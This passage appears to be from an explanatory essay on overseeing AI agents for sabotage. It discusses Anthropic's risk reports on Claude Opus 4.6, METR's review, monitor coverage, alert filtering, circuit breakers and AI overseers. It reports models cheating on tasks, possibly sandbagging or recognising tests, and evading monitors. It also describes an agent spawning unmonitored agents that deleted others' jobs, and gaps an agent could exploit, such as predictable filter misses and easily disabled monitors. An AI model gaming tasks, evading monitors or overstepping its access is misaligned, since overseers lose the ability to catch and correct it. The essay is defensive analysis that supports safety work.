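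Anyone with access to the company's records could now find out whether the claim is true. They could also work out how much protection it offers. If real sabotage is as easy to detect as the planted kind, the chance that neither automatic check flags an attempt is

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 6%

If staff recognise every flagged attempt as sabotage and stop all the copies for good, the agents' chance of ever getting past the checks is also about 6 per cent, however often they try. If staff recognise only one flagged attempt in five and dismiss the others as bugs, the chance rises to about 24 per cent. Six per cent is far too high if a single success could cause severe harm, but the company can see where to improve. Raising the second check's success rate from 50 to 90 per cent would cut the chance from 6 per cent to about 2 per cent.

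Testing this claim takes much less work than proving that an agent almost never succeeds. If a monitor catches 29 planted attempts in a row, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the monitor catches at least 90 per cent of similar attempts. The company also doesn't have to worry that the agent is deliberately underperforming, because people wrote the sabotage. But the result covers only the kinds of sabotage those people thought of, and a more capable agent may think of others.

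None of these conditions requires comparing the agent with a person. Once the company has measured its oversight directly, it doesn't need to know how stealthy the most skilled humans are.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has published more detail about its oversight than the phrase "default oversight" conveys. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judged this risk "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as a whole.

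Oversight is only part of the argument. Anthropic also argued that the model probably had no dangerous goals, could not have hidden such goals from Anthropic's tests, and was poor at long, complicated plans. Of the eight routes to catastrophe it considered, Anthropic rated monitoring and related safeguards as a moderate protection against five and a weak one against the other three. By Anthropic's own account, oversight alone could not have supported the conclusion.

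The evidence on some of the seven points was fairly specific. For example, for more than 90 per cent of employees, an AI monitor examined at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands made by the coding agent Claude Code. Coverage was higher than this, because the monitor also read the earlier actions in each session. But automatic monitoring missed some internal uses of the model, and it didn't cover use by customers at all.

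Anthropic had also tested the monitor on sabotage. The monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial sessions, all 37 sessions in a simpler set, and 98 per cent of another 46. It also caught all five real sessions that researchers had edited to include sabotage. These five were the most realistic but prove little, since a monitor that catches only 55 per cent of such cases would have a 5 per cent chance of catching all five. Anthropic had not tested the whole process from the first alert to the human decision. In April, it had to make a similar qualification to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, clarifying that testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system.

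The evidence on response delay was weaker. The main monitor reviewed actions after they had happened. Anthropic argued that this would usually be soon enough, because most routes to catastrophe probably take at least a few days to become irreversible. An agent that works much faster than people could cause irreversible harm sooner than that, even if it were no stealthier. Anthropic also hadn't evaluated how well follow-up investigations by its staff would catch a misaligned model.

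Anthropic stated when its argument would stop applying to later models, much as Barrett and colleagues recommend. One condition was the discovery that a similarly capable model could plant a lasting backdoor in Anthropic's code undetected. Another was a new model trained with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one.

### What METR found weak

The research organisation METR reviewed an unredacted version of the case and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the four general claims behind that conclusion.

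| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Main weakness METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is unlikely to produce consistent, dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | The argument concentrated on reinforcement learning, but other stages of training could also produce such goals |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals | Agreed | Only minor issues |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | The model may recognise that it is in a test |
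| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | Agreed | Too few direct measurements of those limits |

The claim METR was uncertain about is the closest to a stealth threshold. METR also pointed to bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, such as Opus 4.6 cheating in more than 10 per cent of runs in one set of long software tasks. If the tests missed that, they could have missed something worse. METR considered this a particular weakness for three of the eight routes to catastrophe, including the one in which a model quietly does poor work on safety research.

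The evidence about the model's limits relied partly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noted that five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, or they may have felt pressure to change their answers. METR also had preliminary results suggesting that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was turned off.

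METR said it was more confident in the overall conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to deploy a new model doesn't have that evidence yet.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing the review, and METR then dropped two of its significant objections, including the one about reinforcement learning. The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication. METR says the process led it to reword one minor point, and that it wants to limit the veto to redactions in future.

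### How the claim changed by August

In August, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in raising its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its monitoring had meanwhile expanded. One monitor now covered all extended-reasoning outputs that most employees received from the most common agent software. Another examined a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents.

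The passages that Mowshowitz quotes also describe serious gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with enough situational awareness could predict some of the gaps, and that there were simple ways to disable the monitors. Its newest models didn't mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones, which is mildly reassuring if they were trying. A METR employee who attacked the system found several new vulnerabilities, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

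In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other unmonitored agents that could act without asking permission. Staff found out when an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Monitoring coverage of 99 per cent can still leave a gap like this if the missing 1 per cent includes the most sensitive systems.

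Anthropic's February case also relied on people reviewing code before it entered shared codebases. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of these reviews. If so, one of the forms of oversight named in February had largely disappeared within six months. Under the rule that Barrett and colleagues propose, Anthropic could not have reused the February argument without a replacement for human review.

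### Ten thousand alerts a week

In February, Anthropic's monitor raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Checking each one for three minutes would take 500 hours a week, or the full working time of about 12 people. But three minutes is very short for judging a long coding session. At 24 minutes each, the checks would take 4,000 hours a week, or 100 people working full time.

To handle the load, Anthropic had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, do most of the checking. It removed common kinds of false alarm and summarised what remained. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one transcript for every 500 original alerts.

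METR recommended monitoring close to 100 per cent of Claude Code's actions instead of 10 per cent. If alerts grew in proportion, there would be 100,000 a week, and spending three minutes on each would take 5,000 hours. The increase would probably be smaller, because the monitor already reads the earlier actions in each session and would often flag the same problem again. Still, monitoring more actions would produce more alerts to review, so a developer has to consider coverage and review capacity together.

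Even with a good monitor, most alerts about sabotage will be false alarms. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind has analysed about a million coding tasks with a prototype monitor, and that most of what the monitor flagged came from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to fulfil it. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms may stop looking carefully, as people do with approval requests.

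Filtering the alerts reduces this burden but can discard real sabotage. By August, Anthropic's second stage of filtering was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, according to Mowshowitz. That would reduce 10,000 false alarms to about 54, which one person could check in under three hours. But in two of the cases Anthropic tested, the filter also removed most of the true alerts.

Suppose a monitor flags 91 per cent of sabotage and a filter keeps 40 per cent of those alerts. A single harmful act then has only about a 36 per cent chance of reaching a human reviewer. That could still be enough against a plan with many steps. If the agent has to commit five harmful acts and the misses are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one reaches a reviewer. Mowshowitz adds that random misses are much less worrying than predictable ones, because an agent that can predict them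 can make all five acts look like the kind the filter removes.

### Slowing agents down

Developers can also match the agent's speed to the oversight. If overseers need a time *T* to stop an agent and the most irreversible harm they can accept is *H*, they can limit the agent so that it can't do harm faster than

*H* / *T*

If the company can accept a $1 million loss and needs 30 minutes to respond, it could cap the agent's transfers at about $33,000 a minute. Halving the response delay would let the company double the cap, so faster overseers also make the agent more useful.

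Stock-market circuit breakers are a precedent. They halt trading automatically after a steep fall. In the United States, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next day. Exchanges set these levels in advance, so trading stops without anyone having to find the cause or argue for a halt. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, searched for the fault while the system kept trading.

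A circuit breaker needs a number that changes when something goes wrong. For an agent, this might be the money it has moved, the records it has deleted or the administrator accounts it has created. An agent that writes a deliberately weak cipher changes none of these numbers. An agent that knows the limit can also stay just below it, though this still slows the harm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop that the company now uses in some of its tests. A classifier looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This almost eliminates the response delay for anything the classifier recognises, but doesn't help with what it misses.

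Pauses waste little working time if they affect only the copy that caused the alert. Suppose 20 copies work around the clock and cause 100 false alarms a day, each leading to a ten-minute pause. Pausing one copy each time would waste about 17 of their 480 combined working hours a day, or 3.5 per cent. Pausing all 20 each time would waste up to 69 per cent. The company might therefore stop a single copy on weak evidence and all of them only on strong evidence, though this is risky if the copies are working together.

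The faster an agent works, the larger the share of its time it spends waiting for approvals. Suppose one action in 100 needs approval and each approval takes ten minutes. An employee who takes five minutes over each action spends about 2 per cent of their time waiting. An agent that takes five seconds over each action works for 500 seconds and then waits for 600, so it spends more than half its time waiting. It can do other work in the meantime, but only if that work doesn't depend on the answer. A company can keep most of the benefit of a fast agent by requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo, if it can identify them in advance.

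### AI overseers

Developers are already planning and building systems in which AI models monitor agents and people investigate the most serious alerts. An AI overseer can read each action just before it runs, which no team of people could do for millions of actions. It also doesn't get tired, and a company can run more copies when there is more to check. But the overseer may have the same faults as the agent it watches.

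In February, Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to monitor Opus 4.6, and Sonnet 4.5 to filter the alerts. All three are Anthropic models with similar training. Anthropic trusted the older models as evaluators mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, and because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in wide use. An older model has a longer record, but it is more likely to fail to notice something a newer model does. Using the newest model to monitor itself removes the gap in ability but makes shared faults more likely.

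METR said a message that makes an agent misbehave could also affect its monitor. Such a message might look harmless to people. Anthropic had run a few small tests of whether a model acting as a monitor would ignore bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and observed nothing concerning. METR didn't find the results very informative because it expected that models could recognise these scenarios as artificial. It recommended using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying their judgements.

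A developer can measure whether two overseers have the same blind spots by planting acts of sabotage and counting how many both miss. If each overseer misses 100 of 1,000 acts and their misses are independent, about 10 acts should get past both. A count of 70 would mean a large overlap. Each overseer's detection rate of 90 per cent doesn't reveal that overlap, so an oversight claim has to include the number of acts that both miss.

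Planted sabotage is less useful for finding an AI overseer that shares the agent's goals, because the overseer could report the acts it recognises as tests and ignore the rest. People therefore need to read some sessions that no AI system chose for them. If an agent sabotages one session in 100, a person who reads 50 random sessions a week and recognises any sabotage in them has about a 39 per cent chance of finding a case in the first week and a 99 per cent chance within ten weeks. If the agent sabotages one in 10,000, the chance of finding a case in the first week is about 0.5 per cent.
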